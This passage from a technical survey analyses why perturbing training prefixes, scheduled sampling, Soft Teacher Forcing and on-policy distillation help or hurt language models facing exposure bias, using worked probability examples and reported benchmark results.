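$$\log Q\big(x_t\mid X_{<t}+W\big)-\log Q\big(\tilde x_t\mid X_{<t}+W\big),$$

with the first shift $W$ in both terms, and adjusts the parameters along the gradient of this difference while holding the sampled token fixed. In the example, the sampled tokens are "cat" half the time, just like the real ones, so the two terms cancel on average and the parameters stay where they are. If the model wrote "cat" 70 percent of the time overall, the terms would not cancel, and the update would make "cat" less likely. The correction thus acts on the average prediction and leaves the model free to predict differently under different shifts.

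The program repeats this five times for each token and starts using the debiasing term after 2,000 training steps. Training changes only the perturbation network and a low-rank adapter, a small set of parameters added to the language model's attention layers.

For comparison, Cen, Gu and colleagues also trained models with inserted or replaced words and with NEFTune, both at an intensity of 0.0125. They chose this figure because half of the merged corpus in the earlier work was clean, so its average intensity was half of 0.025. The setups still differ, because the merged corpus includes some completely clean texts, while the baseline with inserted or replaced words trains only on perturbed ones. The figure is harder to interpret for NEFTune. If it refers to the α in Jain and colleagues' formula, the noise was 400 times smaller than the smallest amount Jain and colleagues used in their main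 experiments.

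## What a model learns from perturbed prefixes

Perturbation can turn several true prefixes into the same altered one, so a model cannot directly determine the original from its input. Its best prediction is an average of the possible originals' continuations, with more weight on the more likely originals.

Write $c$ for a true prefix, $P(c)$ for its frequency in human text and $\tilde c$ for an altered prefix. Collect all the training steps in which the model receives the same $\tilde c$. Their target tokens occur with certain frequencies, and the log loss over these steps is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those frequencies. The program altered each prefix without looking at the target, so each target still follows the distribution $P(\cdot\mid c)$ of its own true prefix. The best prediction is therefore

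$$Q^*(x\mid\tilde c)=\sum_c \Pr(c\mid\tilde c)\,P(x\mid c),\qquad \Pr(c\mid\tilde c)=\frac{P(c)\,T(\tilde c\mid c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,T(\tilde c\mid c')}.$$

The weight on an original is large if the original is common and $T$ often turns it into $\tilde c$. If $T$ never changes anything, only $c=\tilde c$ remains in the sum, and the formula reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The formula holds in the limit of unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. A real network is trained on most prefixes only once and has to generalize towards this limit.

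### Two prefixes that turn into each other

Suppose human text contains two prefixes, a and b, equally often. The token X follows a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. During training, the program swaps each prefix for the other 5 percent of the time. When the model receives a, the original was a in 95 percent of cases, so the model learns to predict X with probability

$$0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86.$$

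On clean text, this raises the expected loss after a by 0.0073 nats, the units of log loss with natural logarithms.

Perturbing the prefix during generation as well as training dilutes the prediction a second time. The model reads *a* 95 percent of the time and predicts X with probability 0.86, and it reads *b* the rest of the time and predicts X with probability 0.14. The average probability is 0.824, which raises the loss by 0.0229 nats, about three times the increase from perturbing only the training prefixes.

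Now suppose b is a near-synonym of a, and X follows it with probability 0.88. With training-only perturbation, the model then assigns X a probability of 0.899 after a, which raises the expected loss by about 0.000006 nats. This increase grows roughly with the square of the difference between the two continuation probabilities, so swapping synonyms raises the loss less than a thousandth as much here as swapping unrelated prefixes.

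The frequencies of the prefixes matter too, because swapping at a fixed rate does the most harm to rare ones. If a makes up one percent of the text and b the other 99 percent, most of the a's that the model receives are altered b's. In the original example, it would predict X after a with probability 0.23 instead of 0.9.

### Noise as smoothing

Drawing replacements in proportion to their frequency removes this imbalance. If the program replaces 5 percent of prefixes with draws from the same mix of 1 percent a and 99 percent b, few of the a's the model receives were originally b's, so it again learns 0.86 after a, even though a is rare.

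In 2017, Xie and colleagues linked noise to the smoothing of word counts. A model that predicts from raw counts gives zero probability to any word pair missing from its corpus. Interpolation smoothing fixes this by mixing the estimate for the pair with the overall frequency of the second word.

Let $N(a,x)$ be the number of times the word $x$ follows the word $a$, let $N(x)$ be the count of $x$, and let $p(a)$ be the share of all words that are $a$. The program replaces each context word with probability $\gamma$, drawing replacements by frequency. The expected number of times $x$ now follows $a$ is

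$$(1-\gamma)\,N(a,x)+\gamma\,p(a)\,N(x).$$

The first term counts the pairs that the program left alone, and the second counts occurrences of $x$ whose preceding word it replaced with $a$. The total number of $a$'s stays the same on average, so dividing by it gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,P(x\mid a)+\gamma\,P(x),$$

which is interpolation smoothing. Suppose that "Francisco" follows "San" 60 percent of the time, and that "weather" never follows "San" in the corpus but makes up 0.02 percent of all words. With $\gamma=0.1$, the probability of "Francisco" falls to about 54 percent and that of "weather" rises from zero to 0.002 percent.

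For longer prefixes, Xie and colleagues average the prediction over every combination of kept and replaced words. With two context words and $\gamma=0.1$, the prediction from both words gets 81 percent of the weight, the prediction from each word alone gets 9 percent, and the prediction from neither gets 1 percent. With 20 context words, the prediction from the intact prefix gets only 12 percent.

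They checked that neural networks behave this way by training recurrent models on the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus with 929,000 training tokens. They compared models with nearly identical perplexity on the whole validation set, looking only at word pairs and triples that never occur in the training data. Perplexity on the second word of the pairs was 2,881 without noise and 2,612 with frequency-based replacement. For the triples, it fell from 381 to 365. Noise therefore lowered perplexity on unfamiliar combinations of familiar words, by about 9 percent for pairs and 4 percent for triples.

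Xie and colleagues also describe replacing words with blanks as interpolation, but this holds only if the model averages its predictions over blanked copies of the text at test time, and they tested on clean text. A prefix without blanks cannot be an altered version of another prefix, so the best prediction after it is the true distribution of the next word, and blanking causes no smoothing there. The benefit of blanking must have another source, such as making it harder for the network to memorize exact phrases.

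*Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) instead justifies noising as an approximate form of Bayesian training, which keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights rather than a single value for each. This leads to a data-dependent penalty on large weights. On either account, perturbation is a regularizer, as Schmidt argued.

Noising prefixes regularizes the model, which helps when data are scarce, but *Induced Model Matching* proves that it can make the model miss the true distribution even with unlimited data and a model class that contains that distribution. For example, suppose the next word has a probability of 0.99 given the two preceding words but 0.57 given only the last one. If the training program redraws the earlier of those two words one time in ten, the model learns 0.948 instead of 0.99.

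### Prefixes that no human text contains

Let z be a prefix that never occurs in the data. Clean training puts no term for z in the loss, so a model that gives X a probability of 0.01 after z fits the data as well as one that gives it 0.99. Suppose the program turns a into z 3 percent of the time and b into z 1 percent of the time. Three quarters of the z's that the model receives were originally a's and the rest were b's, so it learns to continue z with a mixture of the text that follows a and b, and predicts X with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$.

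Human text never contains z, so the model can recognize it as altered, and its prediction after a stays at 0.9. Perturbation affects predictions on clean text only when it produces prefixes that also occur in human text.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, measured how often random noise is recognizable in this sense. They replaced 15 percent of input tokens with tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 64,000. On Korean web text, 34 percent of the draws were tokens that never occur in the training corpus, and on chess games 99.7 percent were. Averaged over all positions, the weight on altered originals equals the replacement rate for any corpus, but on real text much of it falls on obviously wrong tokens. The weight on clean contexts was at most 0.058 on their ten real corpora, compared with about 0.14 to 0.15 on an artificial source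 with 1,024 tokens, nearly all of which occur in the data.

Shin and Kim's calculation uses only the token immediately before the prediction. A network that reads the whole prefix can recognize more of the perturbed tokens. For example, "turbine" is an ordinary word but looks out of place in "The old turbine slept near the". With long prefixes, the effect on clean text should be even smaller.

Because the source was artificial, they could compare the trained networks with the true probabilities. Replacement moved the networks' predictions towards the overall token frequencies, as the averaging formula implies. On the most predictable source, the KL divergence from those frequencies fell from 5.31 to 3.57, while the divergence from the true next-token distribution rose from 0.15 to 2.55. On the least predictable source, both divergences fell, with the divergence from the true distribution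 going from 0.60 to 0.30. The networks had read the same two million tokens about 65 times, so this improvement probably reflects less overfitting.

The formula also shows which of a model's own mistakes perturbed training can repair. If a model mistakenly writes "cats chess", random replacement could have produced the same pair by changing either word. The model therefore learns to continue as if one of the two words had been different, and it returns to normal text without making sense of the odd word.

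When a prefix contains a fluent mistake, however, the model learns to treat the prefix as unaltered text and to continue it consistently. With an intensity of 0.025 and uniform draws from 10,000 tokens, the program puts any particular wrong token in a given place with probability 0.0000025. A prefix containing that token is more likely to be altered than clean only if human writers would use the token there, given the rest of the prefix, less than about 2.6 times in a million. The false statement about Frank Headlam's career is far more probable than that.

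Replacing words in training prefixes with synonyms does little harm because the continuations are so similar, but it covers few of the mistakes that a model makes. After any other mistake, what the model writes depends on how the network extrapolates.

### The lower bound that training maximizes

The exact log-likelihood is the logarithm of an average over altered prefixes. Cen and colleagues instead train on the average of the logarithms, which is a lower bound on the exact log-likelihood by Jensen's inequality because the logarithm is concave.

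In the example with a and b, the two objectives have different optima. The average of the logarithms scores each altered prefix separately, so the network learns to predict X with probability 0.86 after a, and this falls to 0.824 when generation perturbs the prefix again. The exact likelihood scores only the average of the predicted probabilities. A network can therefore compensate for the perturbation with sharper predictions, giving X probability 0.944 after a and 0.056 after b, which average to the correct value, $0.95\times0.944+0.05\times0.056=0.9$.

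| Perturbation | X after a, when b is unrelated | Cost in nats | X after a, when b is a near-synonym | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Training only | 0.860 | 0.0073 | 0.899 | 0.000006 |
| Training and generation, average of logarithms | 0.824 | 0.0229 | 0.898 | 0.00002 |
| Training and generation, exact likelihood | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |

Even with the exact likelihood, a model cannot recover very confident predictions. If the true probability of X were 0.99 after a and 0.01 after b, no network could reproduce both, because it receives the wrong prefix 5 percent of the time during generation.

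The exact likelihood takes more computation because the logarithm of an average couples all the altered copies, so a simple program has to hold every copy in memory at once. *Induced Model Matching* solves the same problem in a related method by rewriting the gradient. The gradient of the logarithm of an average is a sum of the gradients for the individual copies, each weighted by that copy's share of the total probability. A program can therefore compute the weights first and then process one copy at a time.

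The objectives also weight the altered prefixes differently. If the true token has probability 0.4 after one prefix and 0.1 after another, the exact likelihood gives the prefixes weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The average of the logarithms gives each a weight of 0.5, so the prefix where the model does worse counts for more than it does under the exact likelihood.

The shortcut of averaging logarithms helps a model learn to recover from mistakes. Suppose that X follows a with probability 0.5 and that the program turns a into the unseen prefix z 2.5 percent of the time. One model predicts X with probability 0.5 after both prefixes, and another predicts it with probability 0.49 after a and 0.89 after z. Both models average 0.5 over altered versions of a, so the exact likelihood is the same for both. The average of the logarithms is highest only when the model predicts 0.5 after both prefixes, so the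 shortcut teaches a sensible continuation after z.

Cen and colleagues drew only one altered copy in their experiments on real text, and with one copy the two formulas are identical. Averaging the logarithms over more copies would make training less noisy but would not change its optimum, while the logarithm of the average approaches the exact likelihood as the number of copies grows.

The debiasing term of Cen, Gu and colleagues corrects the objective instead. With this method, the expected update would be zero at the pair 0.944 and 0.056, since the model's average prediction there equals the truth. They prove that the estimated parameters converge to the set of points where the expected update is zero as the number of training texts grows. They call these points the true parameters, but the theorem does not show that every one of them predicts text well.

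### The extrapolation theorems

Cen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that perturbation helps on unfamiliar prefixes. Take two models of the same class that make identical predictions after every prefix in the training support. No amount of training text can distinguish them, yet they may disagree about an unseen prefix. The extrapolation uncertainty $U(\delta)$ is the largest such disagreement, over all pairs of models and all prefixes within distance $\delta$ of the support:

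$$U(\delta)=\sup_{X':\,d(X',\text{support})\le\delta}\;\;\sup_{Q,Q'\text{ agree on the support}}\mathrm{TV}\big(Q(\cdot\mid X'),Q'(\cdot\mid X')\big).$$

TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. The distance $d$ can be the number of tokens in which two prefixes differ. Cen and colleagues call a class extrapolable if its uncertainty is zero at every distance. An unrestricted class has an uncertainty of 1 after the unseen prefix z, since one member can give X a probability of 1 there and another can give it a probability of 0.

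They compare a base class of models with its perturbed version, in which each prediction is an average over altered prefixes.

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | The base class is extrapolable, and if two perturbed models agree on the support, so do their base models | The perturbed class is extrapolable |
| Contraction | The same condition on agreement, for any base class | The uncertainty over all prefixes is at most $2D(T)$ times that of the base class |
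| Robustness | None | $U(\delta)$ is at most $2C$, where $C$ depends only on $T$ and $\delta$ |
| Extrapolability | For every unseen prefix, some training prefix has exactly the same distribution of altered versions | The perturbed class is extrapolable |

The adaptivity theorem has a short proof. If base models that agree on the support agree everywhere, then their averages over altered prefixes agree everywhere too. The condition on agreement is needed because a perturbed model gives only an average. The two models above are a counterexample to Cen and colleagues' claim that random replacement satisfies this condition when replacements can come from outside the support. They disagree after a, so the class that contains only these two is extrapolable. Their perturbed versions agree after a, the only training prefix, but differ by 0.39 after z, so perturbation raises the uncertainty from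 0 to 0.39.

In the contraction theorem, $D(T)$ is the largest total variation distance between the altered versions of any two prefixes. Perturbation is guaranteed to reduce the uncertainty only if $D(T)$ is below one half. For random replacement with intensity $\alpha$, the proof bounds the distance for two prefixes that differ in $k$ tokens by $1-\alpha^k$. If two 256-token prefixes differ in every token, this bound stays above one half until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.99. Cen and colleagues state their bound for a program that alters only the last few tokens of a prefix. For such a program $D(T)$ is exactly 1, because two prefixes that differ earlier never produce the same altered text.

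The robustness theorem needs no assumption, which makes it the most attractive of the four. For random replacement, its constant is

$$C=\min\{(1-\alpha)\,\delta,\;1\}.$$

At the intensity of 0.025 that Cen and colleagues use on real text, the bound for a prefix one token away from the training data is $2\times0.975=1.95$. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this setting. The highest intensity they tried, 0.4, still gives 1.2. The bound falls below 1 only when the program replaces more than half of the tokens. Their main method inserts synonyms while keeping all the original words, which leaves the altered versions of two different prefixes with even less in common.

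In the extrapolability theorem, uncertainty is zero because the model cannot distinguish some prefixes. Cen and colleagues illustrate this by dividing all prefixes into domains, with at least one prefix from each domain in the training data. The program replaces each prefix with one drawn from a distribution for its domain. If "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Spain is" belong to the same domain, every model in the class gives the same answer to both. Random replacement at an intensity of 0.025 is far from this condition, because the altered versions of two prefixes that differ in one token are 0.975 apart and the theorem requires a distance of zero.

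Zero uncertainty means only that the models in a class agree, and they may agree on something wrong. For example, a class whose only model writes "the" after every prefix is perfectly extrapolable, even though that model is usually wrong.

The averaging formula gives a better reason to expect perturbation to help. When training maximizes the average of the logarithms, each altered prefix has exactly one best prediction, provided the model class contains it. With unlimited data, all the best models therefore agree on every prefix that $T$ can produce from the training text. If $T$ replaces each token with a uniformly random one with some small probability, it can turn any prefix into any other of the same length. A corpus with a single altered copy of the text contains only a tiny share of these prefixes, so in practice the network still has to generalize from them to the rest.

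To test extrapolation, Cen and colleagues trained small networks on 500 of their artificial texts, each up to ten tokens long. They then measured the error in the predicted probabilities after tokens absent from the training data. Perturbation reduced the error, and the reduction grew with perturbation intensity and with vocabulary size, up to 800 tokens.

The design favors perturbation because the program uses the true probability table to pick substitutes, accepting only tokens that the actual next token is likely to follow. When an unseen token appears in an altered text, the token after it is therefore a likely successor, so the altered texts reveal part of the answer that the test scores. A fair version would choose substitutes without the true table.

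### Corrupted tokens as context and as targets

According to the averaging formula, noise that looks like ordinary text should do more harm than obvious noise, because the model cannot recognize it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, ran experiments that bear on this. They start from the fact that every training token has two roles. The model first learns to predict it, as a target, and then uses it to predict later tokens, as context. To separate the roles, they gave the training program two versions of each text and minimized

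$$-\sum_i\log Q(y_i\mid c_{<i}),$$

where $c$ is the version that the model reads and $y$ the version that it predicts. They corrupted $c$, $y$ or both, at the same positions and with the same replacement tokens. Corrupting only $c$ matches the prefix perturbation that Cen and colleagues describe, while their code, which alters whole texts, corresponds to corrupting both.

Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10 percent of the tokens with either random or predictable ones. They drew the random replacements uniformly from the vocabulary. For the predictable ones, they used a small language model to rank the possible next tokens after the clean prefix, then drew a whole word from ranks 10 to 50, so that the word fit the prefix but was wrong. In a sample of positions, a clean model's average loss was 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

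They trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on nine billion tokens of web text for each condition, and measured damage as the increase in loss on clean held-out text. Random and predictable replacement did similar damage when the corruption entered both the context and the targets. Random replacement did more damage when the corruption entered only the targets, and predictable replacement did more when it entered only the context.

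The reversal also appears in individual passages. Yuan and colleagues compared the context-only and target-only models on 19,531 windows of unseen text. The context-only model was worse in 95.1 percent of them with predictable replacement and better in 99.6 percent with random replacement. The order of damage was the same for SmolLM2, a family of small open models, at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and for Qwen3 models that had already finished their original training. At a 10 percent replacement rate, the gap between the two kinds of replacement was 0.06 to 0.09 nats when the replaced tokens were targets and 0.04 to 0.07 when they were context. At 3 percent, the gaps shrank to 0.03 and 0.01 but kept their signs.

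The averaging formula explains the context result. A random token rarely fits its surroundings, so the model can learn to discount it without changing its predictions after clean text. But a predictable wrong word also occurs in similar places in clean text. The model learns to allow for the possibility that the word is wrong, so its predictions after that word become less sharp even when the text is clean.

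Synonyms also fit the prefix, but a further experiment shows why they need not raise the loss. Yuan and colleagues chose replacements that varied independently in how well they fitted the prefix and the following text. When the replacements served as context, a better fit to the prefix slightly reduced the loss if the replacement also fitted the following text, and raised it if not. A good synonym, such as the near-synonym b in the example, fits both, but a word such as "pud" in place of "pudding" or "scratch" in place of "bread" may not.

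All of these losses are on human text, so they measure the harm from perturbation but not its benefit. Training on predictable wrong words might teach a model more about recovering from errors than training on random ones, because predictable wrong words are closer to its own mistakes, but Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate text generated by these models.

In one experiment, a frozen GPT-2 model rewrote 32-token stretches of human text, and the original text resumed after each one. Replacing a stretch with random tokens raised the loss on the first human token after it by 6.4 nats. Text sampled from the model raised it by 8.7 nats, and greedily decoded text by 9.6, even though greedy text was by far the easiest to predict. The generated text had moved to another subject or sentence, so the human continuation no longer followed from it. Models trained with generated passages as context also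 did worse on held-out text than models trained with random tokens in the same places.

This differs from the prefix swap by He and colleagues, who let the model write its own continuation and scored the result. The model could adapt that continuation to the prefix. Any method that puts the model's own words into training prefixes but keeps the human targets has the problem that those targets can't adapt to the changed prefix.

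Yuan and colleagues tried to repair the damage from predictable replacements by using the exact positions of the corrupted tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss increased the damage by 13 percent on GPT-2 and 0.3 percent on SmolLM2, because the model still used them as context. Marking the corrupted tokens in the input, while keeping their losses, recovered 39 percent of the damage on GPT-2 and 41 percent on SmolLM2. The marks made the noise recognizable, so the model was less likely to learn to discount ordinary words.

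Marking the perturbed words in training prefixes would probably keep perturbation from reducing exposure bias. A model that had learned to discount only marked words would be unlikely to discount its own mistakes during generation, because those are unmarked.

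## Training on prefixes the model wrote itself

A developer who wants realistic prefixes can take the replacement words from the model itself. Where the corpus has "The old dog slept near the", a language model is far more likely to replace "dog" with "man" than with a random word such as "turbine" or a synonym such as "hound". But the corpus doesn't show how the new text should continue.

### Scheduled sampling

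Scheduled sampling (Bengio et al., 2015) does not solve this problem. Suppose the training caption for a photograph is "a man rides a horse".

1. The model predicts the first word from the photograph, and the program computes the loss on "a".
2. The program flips a biased coin. With probability $\epsilon$ it puts the true word "a" in the prefix, and otherwise it draws a word from the model's prediction.
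3. The model predicts the second word from this prefix. The program computes the loss on "man", whichever word the prefix contains.
4. The program flips the coin again for the second word and goes on in this way to the end of the caption. Any words the model supplied stay in the prefix.

An untrained model generates nearly random words, so $\epsilon$ starts close to 1 and falls during training. For captions, Bengio and colleagues set it to $k/(k+e^{i/k})$ after $i$ training steps. With $k=1000$, for example, $\epsilon$ starts at 0.999 and reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 steps and 0.04 after 10,000.

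They trained a recurrent network on 75,000 captioned photographs and scored its captions for 5,000 others by their overlap with human captions. They also tried drawing the replacement words uniformly from the vocabulary, to check whether any noise would have the same effect.

| Words in the training prefixes | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Some uniformly random | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
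| Some from the model (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| All from the model | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Putting random words in the training prefixes raised BLEU-4 by 0.4 points and CIDEr by 1.4, compared with 1.8 and 2.6 for scheduled sampling. So part of scheduled sampling's benefit came from noise of any kind, and the rest depended on using the model's own words. The differences are small, and Bengio and colleagues published one figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

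Flipping the coin once per caption, so that each prefix was either all true or all the model's, worked as badly as using only the model's words. Bengio et al. attributed this to consecutive errors amplifying one another early in training. On sentence parsing, scheduled sampling raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1, but with only 40,000 training sentences, they could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch between training and inference or just the overfitting.

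### Why the objective is inconsistent

A training method is consistent if, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it recovers the true distribution. Huszár used two-token texts to show that scheduled sampling is not consistent.

Suppose half of all texts are "thank you" and half are "good morning". When the program replaces the first word with a draw from the model, the second word still comes from the original text, but the model never receives the original first word. Over all such steps, the second word is "you" half the time and "morning" half the time, whichever first word the model reads. The model therefore does best on these steps by ignoring the first word.

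Write $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the overall frequencies of first and second tokens, and $Q_1$ for the model's distribution of first tokens. Up to a constant, the scheduled sampling loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid z))\big]+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid z))\big].$$

The first two terms are those of maximum likelihood, with less weight on the second. The last one covers the replaced tokens, and it is lowest when the model predicts $P_2$ after every first token. Once the model has learned the first token correctly, its best prediction of the second is

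$$\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid z)+(1-\epsilon)\,P_2(x_2).$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, the model learns to write "you" after "thank" with probability 0.75, so a quarter of its texts are "thank morning" or "good you". That share rises to half when $\epsilon$ reaches zero.

This formula is interpolation smoothing with a replacement rate of $1-\epsilon$. Frequency-based replacement also produces interpolation smoothing. Scheduled sampling does more damage for two reasons. First, a decaying schedule can end up replacing most tokens, while Cen and colleagues alter 2.5 percent of them. Second, a word drawn from an accurate model looks exactly like real text, unlike most random words, so the model cannot learn to discount it.

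For longer texts, Huszár suggests that the method pushes a model towards memorizing which words are common at each position and ignoring the prefix. Such a model would recover from any mistake, but only because it ignores the prefix, a trivial kind of recovery that He and colleagues pointed out.

The problem gets worse when the model supplies several words in a row. *Professor Forcing* (2016) notes that the corpus word may then no longer be the correct target. If the program draws "horse" as the second word of the caption, the model reads "a horse" and must predict "rides", though "carries" would fit the photograph better. Researchers limit the problem by keeping runs of model-written words short.

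The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. In parsing, a sentence usually has one correct tree, so the right token at each position is nearly the same whatever the model wrote earlier. The parsing model had a perplexity of 1.1, compared with 7 for the captioning model. A corpus target after a model-written prefix is therefore usually still correct in parsing, sometimes correct in captioning, and seldom correct when a model continues a story. The successes of 2015 came from tasks in which an image, a sentence or a recording narrows down the output, which may be why an inconsistent method did well on them. Huszár guessed that the training had not converged, and that early stopping and the schedule happened to combine well.

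### The transformer version

A recurrent network reads its training text one word at a time, so drawing some of the words from the model takes almost no extra computation. A transformer normally trains on all positions of a text at once. Scheduled sampling, however, has to go through the text in order, because, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains, each choice of prefix token depends on the tokens chosen before it.

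*Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) avoids this problem with two passes. In the first, the transformer reads the true text and predicts every token. The program then replaces some of the true tokens with these predictions, and the transformer trains on the mixed text with the true tokens as targets. Each replacement is predicted from a true prefix, so none depends on an earlier replacement. This makes the method fast, but it leaves out the compounding that scheduled sampling was meant to address.

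Mihaylova and Martins tried several ways to insert a prediction. On German–English translation, using only the most probable word was much worse than teacher forcing, with a BLEU score of 20.6 against 29.6. A weighted average of the embeddings of the five most probable words came close to teacher forcing, at 29.4. On Japanese–English, every averaging variant beat the baseline of 19.5, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, as long as the gradient did not flow back through the first pass. When it did, scores fell on both language pairs. They called the results promising, but no variant beat teacher forcing on the German–English test set.

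### Soft Teacher Forcing

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, October 2026) returned to this design, fine-tuning open models on mathematics problems with worked solutions, and obtained larger gains. As in the 2019 method, the model first reads the true text in one parallel pass and predicts every token of the solution. The method then turns each prediction into a soft token, an average of the embeddings of the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. The best version averages only the five most probable words.

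The new step is that the soft token doesn't replace the true one. At each position the program feeds the model a mixture,

$$\alpha\,e^{\text{soft}}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\text{true}},$$

where $e$ stands for an embedding and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true token is "24" and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, with 0.2 for "42" and 0.1 for "12". With $\alpha=0.5$, the model reads a blend of 85 percent "24", 10 percent "42" and 5 percent "12". The distribution of $\alpha$ is U-shaped, so about 80 percent of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9 and most inputs are almost purely true or almost purely soft. The targets remain the true tokens, the questions remain unaltered, and generation works as usual, one discrete token at a time.

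The main tests used Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Training input | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| True tokens (teacher forcing) | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| True tokens with random noise in the embeddings, best setting | 45.6 | 14.4 |
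| Scheduled sampling, 2019 version | 46.4 | 15.0 |
| True or soft token, chosen at random with equal probability | 48.6 | 13.4 |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.3 | 16.2 |

The method also improved GSM8K scores by 2.1 to 4.1 points on six other models with one to nine billion parameters. It lengthened training by 42 percent and used 14 percent more memory.

The direction of the disturbance matters. Moving an embedding towards words to which the model assigns high probability helped more than adding random noise, which did little. This agrees with the 2015 caption results. The more surprising fourth row uses the same soft tokens as scheduled sampling but replaces half of the true tokens throughout training instead of following a schedule. This change accounts for most of the advantage over scheduled sampling on GSM8K, but the method scored below teacher forcing on MATH.

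The gains also depend on how long training lasts. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma3, Soft Teacher Forcing was 0.5 points worse than teacher forcing after 5,000 steps, 3.8 points better after 10,000 and 0.9 points better after 15,000. For each method, Fahes and colleagues chose the training length that gave the highest accuracy, so the reported accuracies are probably all too high.

One experiment by Fahes and colleagues is evidence against the natural explanation for the improvement, that the model gets used to its own mistakes. They computed some of the soft tokens in sequence, so that each followed earlier soft tokens instead of the true text, as happens in generation. These inputs are closer to what the model will read later, so they should have helped more if exposure bias were the problem. Instead, accuracy fell once more than a few tokens depended on one another in this way. They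 conjecture that a model pretrained by teacher forcing does best when fine-tuning stays close to teacher forcing.

The experiment doesn't rule out exposure bias. As the soft stretch gets longer, the true targets fit the input less well, and this harm could hide a benefit. But another result also counts against exposure bias. When the version that averages over the whole vocabulary generated with soft tokens, as in training, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.5 to 43.3. Fahes and colleagues did not measure how the models behave after their own errors. The simplest reading is that the method is a good regularizer that teaches a model not to rely too heavily on any single token where several were plausible.

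### A retriever that does better with true prefixes

Retrieval shows more clearly what goes wrong when the prefix comes from the model and the target from the data. Hu and Ji (2026) built S²LMR, a retriever that adds each passage it picks to its next query. One of their test questions is "Where was the apple before the bathroom?" To answer it, the retriever must find that John put down the apple, then that he went to the bathroom, and then that he had been in the office.

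The alternative they tested trains the later steps on passages the retriever itself picked. Suppose it wrongly picks a sentence about Mary first. The training data still label John's trip to the bathroom as the next correct passage, so training rewards the retriever for picking it even though nothing in the query now mentions John.

The damage appeared when the documents became very long. On 100 test questions, each with 400,000 candidate passages (about ten million tokens), the version trained on its own picks scored a wrong passage above the right one in 12 percent of cases. The version trained on true picks did so in 4 percent, and its worst miss was by a much smaller margin. As the number of candidates grew from 100 to 400,000, the failure rate on the first pick rose from 0.4 to 10 percent for the version trained on its own picks, but stayed below 3 percent for the version trained on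 true picks.

Exposure bias cannot affect the first pick in either version, because no earlier pick precedes it. The gap at that pick most likely comes from noisy training at the later steps, which damaged the encoder that all the steps share.

This doesn't show that true prefixes are better for every retriever. Beam Retriever, which trains on its own picks, found the complete set of supporting passages more often than S²LMR on two benchmarks with short documents (94 versus 90 percent and 69 versus 67 percent). But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes, because Beam Retriever also reads the query and each candidate together, which is slower and more accurate.

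### Correct targets for the model's own prefixes

Scheduled sampling and the methods derived from it change the prefix but keep the old target. DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm of Ross and colleagues, also changes the target, because an expert labels the situations the program itself gets into. If the program has written "a horse", the expert supplies "carries" instead of "rides". Each round of training uses the labels from all rounds so far. In early rounds the expert can take over some of the steps, because an untrained program gets into situations that a better one would never meet.

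After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, where $u$ is the cost of one error if the expert takes over afterward and $H$ is the length, at least one of the programs has an extra cost of at most $uH\epsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best single program on all the collected situations. This can exceed the error rate on human text alone, since a model of limited capacity has to cover more kinds of situation. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

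No human can supply the next word after every prefix in billions of tokens of machine-written text, but a larger language model can. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes an answer, and a large teacher model reads it and gives its own probability for each token. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report by an AI company, names DAgger as an inspiration and describes a simple version. For each token that the student wrote, the program computes

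$$\log Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $Q$ is the student and $P$ the teacher. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. Averaged over the student's writing, these penalties add up to the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, which is out of reach with a corpus alone. The update is slightly simpler than an exact one, because it ignores the effect of each token on the prefixes that follow. Accounting for that effect did not improve results in practice.

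The method takes little compute because the small model writes the text and the teacher only needs one pass over it. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the following comparison from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All three students had first trained on text the teacher wrote. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
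|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

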